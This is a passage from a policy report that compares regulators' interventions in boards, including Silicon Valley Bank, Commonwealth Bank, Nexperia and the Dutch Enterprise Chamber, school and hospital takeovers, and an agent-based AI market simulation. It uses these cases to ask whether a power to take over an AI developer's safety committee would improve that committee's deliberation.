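Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money in March 2023, and the bank failed within days. On 28 April, the Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of the bank. Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led the review.

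Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that Silicon Valley Bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks. It also concluded that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank became as it grew, and had not done enough about the problems they found. In May 2022, about ten months before the bank failed, supervisors reportedly issued findings on the board's ineffective oversight, the bank's risk management and its internal audit. The bank reportedly had 31 open findings when it collapsed, roughly three times as many as similar banks.

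The supervisors did begin to escalate by lowering the bank's management rating in the summer of 2022 and starting to prepare a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems. They had apparently not completed it by the following March. Zahn (2023), in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*, quotes Barr as saying that the supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action".

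Supervisors may have delayed because they misjudged the danger. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr*, they noticed clear mismanagement months before the collapse but did not realise how critical it was. A long list of findings may have made this worse, since a bank working through 31 problems can look busy while neglecting the one that will cause it to fail.

Barr also blamed a change in supervisory policy after Congress relaxed the rules for midsize banks in 2018. He thought the change had lowered standards and made supervisors less assertive, partly because they felt they needed more evidence before acting. The pseudonymous writer bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, called conclusions like this the most interesting in the review but also "the most nebulous". A change in atmosphere is hard to document. *A Mea Culpa from the Fed*, from the think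 tank American Action Forum, instead points to inflation and the Fed's own interest rate rises.

Both accounts could be partly right, because higher rates caused the losses and a better-run bank would have prepared for them. But Barr took up his post in July 2022, so he had an interest in blaming his predecessors' policy. His criticism of how slowly supervisors acted is more persuasive, because some of the delay happened after he arrived.

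Tougher action on the board might have come too late. Many of the bonds had already lost value by the summer of 2022, and even if the directors had started asking better questions, they would still have had to sell the bonds at a loss or find new capital.

### American policy after the failure

Barr's covering letter set out changes that the Federal Reserve had begun to make, needed to make or should make, according to Arnold & Porter's *Federal Reserve, California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation Reports on Failure* (2023). He wanted supervisors to act sooner and more forcefully when they found serious problems.

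The policy changed after Barr gave up the supervision post in February 2025. Michelle Bowman, who succeeded him in June, wanted examiners to focus on material financial risks instead of procedures and paperwork. The Federal Reserve published principles to that effect in November. In October, two other federal bank regulators had proposed similar limits on their own findings.

There is a reasonable case for supervisors issuing fewer findings. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors wrote findings on many subjects while a fairly ordinary and visible interest rate risk grew. A shorter list might have made the risk easier to notice.

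But a board's failure to challenge management firmly looks like a procedural problem until the bank loses money. APRA's chairman described Commonwealth Bank in 2018 as "well-capitalised and financially sound". An examiner required to show a material financial risk first might have struggled to issue a finding about directors who did not read audit reports, and would have had even more trouble justifying an A$1 billion charge.

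### Why Commonwealth Bank's board changed

Regulators could have taken over either bank, so that power cannot explain why the results differed. The table compares the steps they took short of a takeover.

| | Commonwealth Bank | Silicon Valley Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | A capital charge from the start, and lower performance scores for senior staff | A lower rating, with a stronger measure still in preparation |
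| Deadlines | A plan within 60 days, then dated milestones | Timetables for individual findings, which supervisors did not enforce firmly enough |
| Checking | An outside reviewer every three months, then APRA | The supervisors' own examiners |
| Condition for release | Every recommendation addressed and the improvements shown to last | Each finding closed separately |
| Publicity | The inquiry's report and the reviewer's reports were public | Findings were confidential until after the failure |

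The cost of delay and the condition for release probably mattered most, because the cost gave the bank a reason to finish and the condition defined what it had to do. Outside checking made it harder for the bank to pretend it had met the condition. The publicity also helped, though the bank's reputation was already poor.

The comparison is unfair to the American supervisors in one respect, because APRA was dealing with a sound bank and could wait four years for it to improve. Promontory's first report came five months after the undertaking, and its second almost eight months after. On the same schedule, a reviewer appointed at Silicon Valley Bank in May 2022 would have reported only twice before the bank failed. A regulator facing an urgent danger would have to restrict the business first and improve the board later, as Baldwin and Black recommend for catastrophic risks.

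Commonwealth Bank might also have changed without the charge. It had a new chair from 2017 and a new chief executive in 2018. AUSTRAC was suing it, and a Royal Commission, a powerful public inquiry, was examining misconduct across Australian banking. Laker and colleagues had seen more challenge on the board before APRA imposed anything. Mirea Raaijmakers, a former Dutch bank supervisor, says in Starling Insights' *Supervisors on Supervision* that people must "feel the pain in order to really change", and gives Australia as an example.

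The scandal is therefore the better explanation for why the bank started to change, but it explains less well why the bank was still working on the same plan in 2021, after public attention had moved on. The same collection of supervisors' views includes the complaint that banks attend to culture during a crisis and then learn to tolerate the remaining problems. APRA's charge kept some pressure on the bank, and its quarterly reviewer would have noticed if the bank had lost interest.

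APRA also asked 36 large banks, insurers and pension trustees to assess themselves against the inquiry's findings. In July 2019 it imposed a A$500 million charge on National Australia Bank for weaknesses in the bank's self-assessment, according to FX News Group's *Australian regulator removes NAB's operational risk capital add-on*. Westpac gave an undertaking in December 2020 after a separate investigation, and APRA later removed the last A$500 million of Westpac's charge too. These cases show that APRA could repeat the method, but all three banks were under the same public pressure, so the cases do not separate the effect of the charge from that of the scandals.

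National Australia Bank had to hold more capital because it described its weaknesses honestly, and this may also have discouraged candour.

### Dutch psychologists in the boardroom

Most supervisors judge a board from its papers and from interviews. The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), also studies how directors behave towards each other. It began supervising behaviour and culture in 2011 and employs psychologists as examiners, who use surveys and interviews and sometimes sit in on board meetings. Raaijmakers and Scholten (2014), in *Reflectie in de bestuurskamer*, describe their own work as giving directors feedback on their behaviour and holding them responsible for the culture of their institutions.

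The examiners look for patterns that rarely appear in meeting minutes. A dominant executive may settle every question, a board may split into two camps, or senior managers may keep quiet because they feel insecure. VoxEU reported 52 early examinations, covering 20 banks, 16 insurers, 10 pension funds and 6 trust offices. Directors may behave differently when a psychologist is watching.

The best evidence on results comes from DNB's own review of its examinations of 19 banks since 2015, *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023). Most of the banks had tried to improve their decisions, for instance by sharing information earlier and recording the opinions of risk and compliance staff. DNB saw boards reflect more on their own habits at banks it had returned to several times. However, the executive board's decision-making was still a problem at about half of the 19 banks, and risk staff often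 joined the discussion too late to influence it.

DNB mostly chose banks that already worried it and did not compare them with similar banks it had left alone. Troubled boards may improve without intervention, and DNB was assessing its own work. The review is more believable because much of it is unflattering, including to DNB. One of the banks examined repeatedly felt misunderstood by DNB, which thought this attitude could get in the way of self-criticism.

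DNB also suspects that supervisors can make boards worse. Many of the directors it studied had what it calls an "action reflex", a habit of rushing to fix a problem before finding out what caused it. Detailed questions and compulsory measures from a supervisor may strengthen that habit. DNB found that programmes with every step planned in advance work for improving processes but work poorly for changing behaviour, because people need room to experiment and make mistakes.

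Commonwealth Bank's plan was a programme of that kind, and Promontory Australia credited its strict management for much of the success. The two views can be reconciled. Deadlines can get audit reports to directors, which gives those who read them something to argue about. Whether the directors then listen to each other depends on things that are hard to schedule, which may be why APRA waited another year after the last milestone.

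DNB's review also found that when executives fell out, their supervisory boards often replaced only one or two of them. The remaining executives then felt that the conflict had not been their fault, the newcomers faced unrealistic expectations, and in most cases the same problems returned.

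## The Dutch Enterprise Chamber and the intervention at Nexperia

The Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal can appoint a director with the deciding vote to a company's board. It did this in October 2025 at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen, just after a Dutch minister had taken a veto over the company's decisions. The minister suspended his veto within two months. The court's measures were also meant to be temporary, but its appointees were still in place in November 2026. By then the company had in effect split in two, and the appointees were looking for new investors.

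### How the inquiry procedure works

Under the Dutch Civil Code, a company, trade unions and shareholders with a large enough stake can ask the Chamber to investigate how the company is run. So can the advocate general, a public lawyer attached to the court, if the public interest requires it. The Chamber cannot start a case itself. The applicant has to show well-founded reasons to doubt the company's policy or the conduct of its affairs. This is easier than proving mismanagement, which the Chamber considers only after investigators have reported.

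An investigation often takes more than six months, so the Chamber can order immediate measures to protect the company in the meantime. It can suspend a director, appoint a temporary one, or transfer shares to an administrator who casts the votes. If it later finds mismanagement, it can dismiss directors and annul decisions.

*Uitstotingsverzoek bij onoplosbare impasse joint venture-vennootschap* (Schreurs, 2025) discusses a more ordinary case, in which the two shareholders of a car-dismantling business had reached a deadlock. In August 2025 the Chamber ordered an inquiry and appointed a director who had the deciding vote and could sign for the company alone.

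This is a takeover as this report uses the term, but it is meant to get the board deciding again. The appointee joins the board and hears its discussions, unlike an official who sends orders from a ministry. In the earlier example of the safety committee, a sixth member with a deciding vote could insist on ten days to read the report, and the other five could still argue with her. But they might also stop preparing and leave every decision to her, and the committee would then deliberate no more than before.

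*Het recht van enquête* (2009), the empirical study of the procedure by Kees Cools and colleagues, predates a 2013 change in the law that gave companies a general right to apply. It is therefore a poor guide to cases like Nexperia's, in which directors applied in the company's name. Settlement rates are also hard to interpret as a measure of success. Two shareholders may settle because an independent director got them talking again, or because one had lost his votes and could no longer hold out.

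### The minister's veto

Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and consumer electronics. The Chinese company Wingtech bought it in 2019, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, became Nexperia's chief executive. From late 2023 Nexperia held voluntary talks with the Dutch government about economic security. According to *Nexperia*, by the lawyer Hennis (2025), the company promised to set up a supervisory board with powers of its own but did not do so.

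The government had therefore persuaded Nexperia to agree to an internal check on its chief executive, but the company then failed to create it. The minister also had a severe power under the Goods Availability Act of 1952. No minister had ever used the Act, however, so it probably had little influence on Nexperia during the talks.

Vincent Karremans, the minister of economic affairs, invoked the Act on 30 September 2025. He explained his reasons to parliament two weeks later, in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He had received serious indications that Zhang was improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company Zhang owned. For up to a year, the order let the minister block decisions that might harm Nexperia's production, knowledge or survival, while ordinary production could continue.

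The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) and the news report *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025) describe the minister as having the power to reverse decisions as well as block them. The minister's letters to parliament mention only blocking. Taylor Wessing also points out that the Act contains no criteria for using such powers, which seems to leave the minister a lot of discretion.

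In November, Karremans told parliament that the order made the state a supervisor that could assess decisions and stop harmful ones, and he rejected news reports that described it as a seizure of control (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025). He was right in the sense that the court, not he, changed who sat on the board and who voted the shares.

### The court's appointees

Some of Zhang's fellow directors applied to the Enterprise Chamber on 1 October, the day after the minister's order. They had been considering this before the minister acted, according to the law firm CMS. The Chamber granted interim measures within hours, without hearing Zhang or Wingtech. Hennis believes it had never done this before. It heard both sides a few days later and kept Zhang suspended.

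The Chamber had two main reasons for doubting how Nexperia was run. First, Zhang had apparently got Nexperia to order €200 million of wafers, the silicon discs from which chips are cut, from a struggling company in which he had an interest. Nexperia did not need the wafers and could not use them. Second, Nexperia still had no supervisory board, despite a voluntary promise to create one. Zhang had instead increased his control by dismissing a fellow director and several important managers. Failure to keep the promise therefore had a legal consequence, even though the government had no contract to enforce.

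| | Minister | Enterprise Chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | The minister himself | Directors acting for the company |
| Legal test | The minister considers an order necessary to keep goods available in an emergency | Well-founded reasons to doubt the company's policy or conduct |
| Interest protected | Dutch and European supply of chips | Nexperia and its business |
| Effect on the board | A veto over harmful decisions | Chief executive suspended; a temporary non-executive director with the deciding vote |
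| Effect on the owner | None on its shares | An administrator holds all the shares except one |
| What happened next | Suspended on 19 November 2025, except for a duty to report transfers of production and knowledge | Still in force in November 2026 |

Wingtech's holding company kept one share to attend shareholder meetings and receive information. It still owns the other shares, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, but it has lost its voting majority for the duration of the case. Nexperia's finance chief became interim chief executive, so people who knew the business continued to run it alongside the court-appointed director, Guido Dierick.

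The government has repeatedly described the two interventions as separate, and legally they were, but they affected each other. Hennis reports that the Chamber justified acting without a hearing partly on the grounds that the minister's order and new American export restrictions endangered Nexperia's operations. The state also joined the case as an interested party and supported the directors' requests, as Karremans later confirmed (Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs, 2025). When he suspended his order, he cited the court's measures as a reason he felt safe doing so.

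On 11 February 2026, after a public hearing, the Chamber ordered a full investigation and kept its measures in place. It found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest without due care. It also found indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under threat of American sanctions, without internal consultation. In January, his lawyer had disclosed that Nexperia had explored selling its European factories, under the name "Project Rainbow", without telling other executives (IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026)). The investigators' task includes examining how the board made decisions.

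Zhang's lawyers portrayed him as a successful businessman leading the company through geopolitical trouble. That could explain why he wanted a new strategy, but not why he kept it from the people who were supposed to discuss it with him.

### The effect on supply

Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia, where factories cut them into chips and package and test the chips. Before the dispute, a plant in Dongguan in southern China handled about 70% of its shipments, the head of its Chinese business said in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

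China responded to the intervention with export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites. Karremans dates them to 4 October 2025 and Taylor Wessing to 14 October. Customers ran short of chips, and carmakers including Honda had to stop producing some models. Exports began to recover after the United States and China announced a deal on 1 November. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) describes the suspension as a constructive step after talks with Beijing.

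The supply problems continued because the company had split. The Chinese business complained that headquarters had stopped sending it wafers, and headquarters replied that the Chinese business was ignoring its instructions. Dierick's power to settle votes in Nijmegen did not let him control the factory in Dongguan. Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026) reported that in October 2026, a year after the court stepped in, Nexperia still could not get a proper answer when it asked its Chinese subsidiaries for financial information.

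Nexperia's two halves are becoming less dependent on each other. The Chinese business has looked for other sources of wafers and gradually rebuilt its supply chain, while Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and with outside manufacturers. This should ease the shortages, but it also makes reunification less likely.

It is hard to say how much of this the court caused. The Chamber dates the split to the period after its October measures, but the minister's order and China's export controls came within days of those measures. Karremans argues that European wafer production would soon have disappeared without intervention. Project Rainbow makes it more plausible that Europe would have lost the factories, although Zhang's lawyer presented it as a way to avoid an American blacklist. If Karremans is right, the shortages may have been worth enduring, but nobody can observe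 what Zhang would have done without the intervention.

An AI developer with its staff and computers in one country might be easier to keep from splitting up. But its researchers could still resign, leaving a court's appointee in charge of a committee that nobody could properly brief about the model.

### Why control has not returned

Wingtech has fought the takeover in Dutch and Chinese courts. In November 2025 it appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, objecting to the state's role and to judges acting without hearing its side, Just Auto reported. In May 2026 it sued Nexperia companies and managers in China for 8 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion. A Chinese court froze assets worth 2.14 billion yuan in August. On 2 November another order barred several Nexperia companies and managers from selling shares, assets or intellectual property, with fines of 100,000 yuan a day, according to Infobae's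 *La china Wingtech rechaza dividir Nexperia* (2026). In the Netherlands, Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese subsidiaries.

On 11 November, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims from a Chinese lawsuit, including one to have the investigation called off, and not to obstruct Nexperia's business. Wingtech says most of these obligations carry a fine of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €100 million each and €300 million in total (Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026)). If Wingtech violated one of them continuously, it would reach the limit after 20 days and owe no further fines for that obligation. Wingtech says that it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China.

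The Chamber also confirmed that its appointees may explore long-term solutions, and they are asking whether investors would want a minority or a majority stake. Wingtech said the appointees had already proposed a "Two Circles" structure, in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outsiders would control the rest, and called this expropriation. The appointees reply that they are not currently preparing to sell a majority stake or trying to divide the company, and that Wingtech's own actions have in effect separated the Chinese business.

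There is a reasonable argument that returning control now could endanger Nexperia, given the export controls in several countries where it operates. But bringing in a new majority owner would make the current owner's temporary loss of votes permanent. Zhang has been suspended for more than a year without any published finding of mismanagement, and the longer the measures last, the less they resemble the short interventions that suit a deadlocked joint venture. Immediate measures can continue until a party persuades the Chamber that they are no longer necessary. A law on AI safety committees could instead set an end date and require the regulator to justify any extension.

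### A judge's power compared with a minister's

The Enterprise Chamber acted within a day, fast enough to affect the Monday launch in the earlier example. It could act that quickly because directors inside Nexperia knew what was happening and were willing to bring a case. The five committee members who approved the launch without reading the report probably wouldn't bring one. A regulator would need its own right to go to court, like the advocate general's in Dutch law, and a way to find out about the meeting in time. It would also need a broader ground than deadlock, which is the main ground on which American courts can appoint directors to a charity.

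A judge who has to protect the company may also be the wrong person to protect the public. At Nexperia the two interests largely coincided, since moving money and technology to Zhang's other business would have hurt both. A reckless AI release, however, might be profitable for the company. It would most easily meet the Chamber's test for intervention if it also threatened the company's survival, or if the company's purpose included safety.

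The judicial route has better safeguards. The Chamber had to apply a legal test and hear Wingtech, though belatedly, while the minister chose when to act under a law that sets no criteria. He also had reasons to act that went beyond the company. American officials had warned the Netherlands in June 2025 that Nexperia might lose access to the American market if Zhang stayed, according to Dutch News' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). Karremans says he acted without instructions from any country, but a court could make that claim more believably.

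The minister could negotiate over his order, and he suspended it when that helped chip shipments resume. Judges cannot withdraw a ruling to satisfy a foreign government. Their independence also did little to calm the dispute, because Wingtech regards the court's measures as expropriation too. Before the January hearing, van Gerven (2026) wrote in *The courts won't resolve the Nexperia conflict* that the Chamber could rule on governance, but not quickly enough.

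## Statistical studies of threatened and actual takeover

Researchers cannot tell from single cases such as Nexperia and Commonwealth Bank what would have happened without the intervention. With enough cases, they can compare organisations that faced a threat or a takeover with similar ones that did not. They have done this for schools, polluters and savings institutions, but apparently not for AI developers. In schools, the threat of a first sanction seems to have raised maths scores slightly, while takeovers had mixed results. None of the studies isolates the effect of advice.

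### What a good test needs

If the argument for reserved powers is right, a committee will consider a regulator's advice more seriously when the regulator could take the committee over. To test this, researchers would need to give similar advice to similar committees and randomly choose which ones face a credible threat of takeover. They would measure the four signs of deliberation in both groups. Testing committees with a mock release that has a hidden flaw, like the mock studies suggested for research review boards, would produce evidence that is harder to fake than minutes. A third group that received no advice would show whether advice has any effect without a threat.

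There is no comparable study of AI developers. None of the laws written for frontier AI lets a regulator take over a safety committee, so there is no group of developers facing that threat to study. OpenAI is a partial exception, since the attorneys general could ask a court to remove directors of its nonprofit, but one company is too few for a statistical study.

The industry may also be too small for such a study. Suppose committees change their decision after 30% of recommendations made without a threat of takeover and 50% of those made with one. Researchers would need about 93 recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a dozen developers each had four major releases a year, with one recommendation per release, it would take almost four years to collect the roughly 186 recommendations needed. It would actually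 take longer, because decisions by the same committee are not independent.

### North Carolina's escalating sanctions

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 created something like an enforcement pyramid for American schools that received federal money for poor students. Each year a set proportion of a school's students, and of each large subgroup, had to pass the state's tests. Sanctions grew if the school kept missing the target in the same subject. After a second miss the district had to offer students transfers to better schools, and after a third it had to offer tutoring. A fourth miss led to "corrective action", such as a new curriculum or new staff.

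After a fifth miss the school had to write a restructuring plan, and after a sixth it had to carry the plan out. It could become a charter school, replace its principal and most of its staff, submit to a state takeover, hand its management to another organisation, or make a similarly large change.

The economists Thomas Ahn and Jacob Vigdor studied these sanctions in North Carolina, using test results from 2002–03 to 2008–09. They had more than 8,000 yearly school records and 1.7 million measurements of changes in students' scores. They compared schools that narrowly missed the target with schools that narrowly met it. Such schools should otherwise be much alike, so a later difference between them is probably due to the sanction. The results of this method, called regression discontinuity, apply only to schools near the cut-off.

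A school that missed its target once faced only the threat of a sanction, so Ahn and Vigdor could measure the effect of the threat by itself. After each later miss, a school usually faced one sanction and the threat of the next. From 2006, the state let seven districts reverse the order of transfers and tutoring, which made the effects of the early stages easier to separate. After a sixth miss, there was no further sanction to threaten, so any improvement should have come from the restructuring itself.

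The table gives their main estimates as a percentage of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely students' scores vary.

| Consequence of narrowly missing the target | Reading | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of having to offer transfers | No significant effect | +4.7% |
| Threat of having to offer tutoring | No significant effect | +2.8% |
| Having to offer transfers or tutoring | No significant effect | No significant effect |
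| Corrective action | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Having to write a restructuring plan | Nearly −6%, borderline significance | No significant effect |
| Having to carry out the plan | +2.6%, borderline significance | +5.5% |

These effects are small. A gain of 5.5% of a standard deviation would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The estimate for the transfer threat is also fragile, because its sign reversed when Ahn and Vigdor used a narrower range of schools around the cut-off. The estimates for the tutoring threat and for restructuring in maths were more robust.

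The schools that had to write a restructuring plan are the closest match to a committee facing a reserved takeover power. Their existing leaders were still in charge and knew that many of them could lose their jobs if their schools missed their targets again. Yet maths scores did not improve, and reading scores may have fallen. Writing the plan may have taken time away from teaching, or the fall may be due to chance. Ahn and Vigdor also speculate that good leaders had already got their schools out of the sanctions process, in which case the most severe threat fell on the leaders least able to respond to it.

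Restructuring itself raised the share of teachers who left by three to five percentage points, from about 20%. The share of principals who no longer worked as principals anywhere in the state rose by 6 to 18 points, from about 30%, though this estimate is imprecise. Ahn and Vigdor take the wider results as a sign that poor leadership was the main obstacle at these schools. That is plausible, but the restructuring plans varied a lot, so the study cannot separate the effect of new leaders from the effects of the other changes that came with them.

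School leaders may also have been responding to voters. Holbein (2013), in *When Schools Fail*, found that turnout in the next school board election was 2.5 percentage points higher around schools in North Carolina that had narrowly failed. Public failure thus put some political pressure on school leaders, apart from the official sanction. A regulator that published its criticism of a safety committee would likewise have trouble telling whether the committee had responded to the legal threat or to the publicity.

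### State takeovers of school districts

A state can also take over a whole school district by replacing some or all of the elected school board or the superintendent, the district's chief executive. *A Shock to the System* (Schueler and Bleiberg, 2019) reports that at least 34 states had the power to take over schools or districts. District takeover is much closer to taking over a safety committee than tutoring is, because the state replaces the people who make the decisions.

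In *Do state takeovers of school districts work?*, Beth Schueler and Joshua Bleiberg studied the 35 takeovers between 2010–11 and 2015–16. They compared the change in test scores after each takeover with the change in districts that kept local control, and on average found no evidence of improvement. Chalkbeat's *Struggling schools don’t get a boost from state takeovers, study shows* reports that English scores generally dipped in the first few years and that the effect had disappeared by the fourth. There was no clear effect on maths in any year.

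The effects of takeovers varied widely around the average. Schueler and Bleiberg's *Evaluating Education Governance* reports that takeovers were least effective in districts that had higher scores to begin with. This seems sensible, since those districts had less room to improve but could be disrupted just as much. Some takeovers did work, but UVA School of Education and Human Development's *Q&A*, published when Texas took over Houston's schools, calls these successes outliers. With 35 cases, it is hard to find out what the successes had in common.

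The main difficulty is selection bias, because states take over school districts that are already doing badly. This can mislead researchers in either direction. A district that has just had an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year whoever runs it, which would make a takeover look useful. But a district in long-term decline might keep getting worse for a while under even the best new leaders, which would make a takeover look harmful. Comparing changes in scores rather than the scores themselves removes the effect of permanent differences between districts, but bias remains if the districts' scores were already changing at different rates.

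A district's risk of takeover depends on more than its performance. Lyon, Bleiberg and Schueler (2024), in *How State Takeovers of School Districts Affect Education Finance, 1990 to 2019*, note that takeovers have been more common in districts serving marginalised communities. They found that takeovers increased spending. However, according to Education Week's *State Takeovers of School Districts Still Happen. New Research Questions Their Value* (2024), majority-Black districts, which states target most often, rarely received more than a small share of the increase. The same legal power can evidently have quite different effects in different places.

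Schueler and Bleiberg also did not measure the effect of the threat of takeover, so their result is not evidence against reserved powers. They compared districts that a state took over with similar districts in the same state, which the state could also have taken over. If the threat had made every district in the state try harder, scores would have risen in both groups and the comparison would not have shown the gain. Measuring the threat's effect would require comparing states that have the power with states that lack it, and those states differ in many other ways.

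### Hospitals in special measures

England's National Health Service is run partly by trusts, public bodies that each manage one or more hospitals or other services. From July 2013, a badly performing trust could enter "special measures for quality", which combined extra help with closer supervision. *Special Measures for Quality and Challenged Providers* (Fulop, Capelas Barbosa and colleagues, 2019) explains that trusts entered if inspectors rated them inadequate for leadership and in one other area. Officials also kept a watch list of "challenged" trusts at risk of entering, and these received support too.

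The watch list looks like a ready-made test of a threat. *The Special Measures for Quality and Challenged Provider Regimes*, an evaluation of both schemes, examined data on 59 trusts that had been through one or both of them by September 2019. It sorted them into four groups:

- trusts that went from the watch list into special measures
- trusts that were on the watch list for a time but never entered special measures
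- trusts that left special measures, earned better ratings and did not return
- trusts that spent at least two years in special measures or entered more than once

The trusts on the watch list that never entered special measures may have had milder problems from the start, and the watch list gave them help as well as a warning, so it is unclear how much the threat itself helped them. The evaluation included detailed case studies of eight trusts, selected partly for how their performance had developed. A sample this small and selective can help explain how managers reacted, but it cannot be used to estimate the average effect of special measures.

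Still, hospital inspections come closer than test scores to measuring deliberation. *What Does a Systems Approach to Quality Improvement Look Like in Practice?* lists the questions inspectors ask, including whether a trust's leaders promote an open and fair culture. A better leadership rating would therefore be relevant evidence, although inspectors usually know which trusts are in special measures and may expect to see progress. A recovery support programme has since replaced special measures.

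### Volunteers under threat, and banks without examiners

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency invited companies to reduce their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995, compared with 1988. The 33/50 programme was voluntary, and companies faced no penalty for refusing to join or for missing the goals. But the agency could also inspect their factories and enforce pollution law against them, which gave it leverage over the companies it invited.

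Robert Innes and Abdoul Sam (2008) studied which companies joined the programme and what happened afterwards. Their results fit the theory that companies joined partly because they expected easier treatment. Participants later faced less regulatory scrutiny, and the programme together with this reward was associated with lower pollution. On this account, the threat works because a company that follows the advice can expect fewer inspections. An AI regulator could similarly demand less information from developers with a good record.

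The programme's effect is hard to isolate because companies chose whether to join, and those that already planned to cut pollution had a strong incentive to join and take the credit. Innes and Sam used statistical methods to correct for this, but these corrections depend on assumptions about why companies join. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna (2007) concluded instead that pollution had been falling anyway and that the programme did not explain the decline. Even if Innes and Sam are right, lower emissions do not show whether any board discussed the matter.

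John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied a cleaner natural experiment, in which chance played a larger part. In 1983 the federal regulator of savings and loan associations, a type of American bank that mainly made mortgage loans, moved one of its district offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisory staff did not move with it, and the number of examinations in the district fell by about a third. The regulator did not choose this district for having unusually good or bad institutions.

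Kandrac and Schlusche compared these institutions with others that operated under the same rules but kept their examiners. The institutions with less supervision made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more. The comparison is imperfect because the district included Texas, where the oil and property industries collapsed later in the decade.

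The regulator in Dallas kept its formal powers, including the power to close a failing institution, but it was less likely to notice that one was in trouble. In the earlier formula, the cost of a takeover did not change, but the chance of one probably fell. The study is therefore good evidence that routine examination matters. It is weaker evidence about threats, because the institutions also lost the examiners' advice and their help in finding problems that managers had missed.

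### Better results without better decisions

Outcomes such as test scores, emissions and bank failures can improve without any committee deliberating more carefully. Ahn and Vigdor review several examples from schools. David Figlio and Joshua Winicki found that Virginia schools threatened with severe sanctions changed their lunch menus at the time of the tests. Figlio found that Florida schools under pressure suspended students more often around the test dates. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt documented outright cheating by teachers in Chicago, where schools also faced sanctions for low scores.

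A sugary lunch might raise a test score, but it isn't a sign of deliberation. Similarly, a safety committee threatened with takeover could ask for the tests that the model was most likely to pass. The regulator would then see better results even though the committee had become worse.

A committee can also deliberate well and still approve a model that later causes harm for reasons nobody could have foreseen. Schools produce new scores every year, but catastrophes should be rare, so several years without one would be little evidence of how well a committee works.

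Researchers could narrow the gap by measuring decisions directly. North Carolina's schools had to write improvement plans after they first missed a target, and researchers could have checked whether threatened schools considered more options or changed their plans after teachers objected. Ahn and Vigdor's data could not show this, nor could the data on districts, polluters and savings institutions.

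### A simulated market with a regulator

If there are too few AI developers to study, researchers might simulate some. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which AI companies compete for users partly on test scores. Language models play the strategy teams of six companies, several funders and a regulator, while fixed rules determine what customers and the media do. Each simulation covers 40 months.

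Dave and colleagues simulated what happens when the designers of AI tests keep the questions secret. The simulated regulator can ask for voluntary commitments, publish an advisory, require safety disclosures, commission an audit, impose a financial penalty or open an emergency investigation. The study does not compare advice with sanctions, because every simulation it reports has the same type of regulator, whose audits are advisory and cannot block a release.

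The model would also need changes before researchers could use it to answer the question, because its designers decided in advance what most interventions do. For example, an audit makes a company's research 15% less efficient for three months, and a company under sanction is 25% less likely to have an incident. In a simpler version without language models, companies shift money to safety according to how many times the regulator has recently targeted them. The programmers chose to count an advisory and a penalty equally, so both have the same effect on safety spending.

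In the version with language models, the instructions to the simulated companies omit what the regulator has done. A company learns of an intervention only through its effects, such as slower research, so the regulator's reasons cannot persuade it and the prospect of further intervention cannot deter it. Dave and colleagues also tried removing the regulator and drew no conclusion; the effects on how far one company dominated the market were small or changed direction between runs. They suggest, but have not run, a study in which companies promise to spend money on safety and the regulator later checks and penalizes those that broke the promise.

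Even a well-designed simulation would be weak evidence about real boards, because a simulated strategy team is one language model writing a plan. It has no colleagues to contradict, no salary to lose and no lawyer advising it on what to leave out of the minutes. Results also vary by model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned incidents in about 62% of its monthly plans, compared with 33% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 21% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A researcher who treated such mentions as a sign of careful deliberation could therefore reach a different conclusion by switching models. Dave and colleagues describe their simulation as a way to produce hypotheses and say that it does not predict any real market.

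### Threat, takeover and advice alone

There is reasonable evidence that threats produce small improvements in outcomes. The best evidence concerns an early and fairly mild threat against schools that were close to meeting the target. The more severe threat of restructuring produced no visible improvement in North Carolina, so a takeover power will not necessarily work better than a modest sanction just because it is more frightening. Evidence from savings institutions suggests that a regulator with a limited budget may get more from extra examiners than from a harsher penalty. It remains unknown whether a threat makes a board deliberate.

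Actual takeover has a weaker record. State takeovers of school districts did not raise test scores on average, while restructuring single schools seems to have helped, at least in maths. One possible reason is that restructuring often replaced principals and teachers, who work with students every day, while a district takeover replaced a board or superintendent. If that is right, a regulator that replaced a safety committee but left the same managers and researchers in place might change little. Two studies with different methods are not enough to establish this explanation, and the successful district takeovers are some evidence against it.

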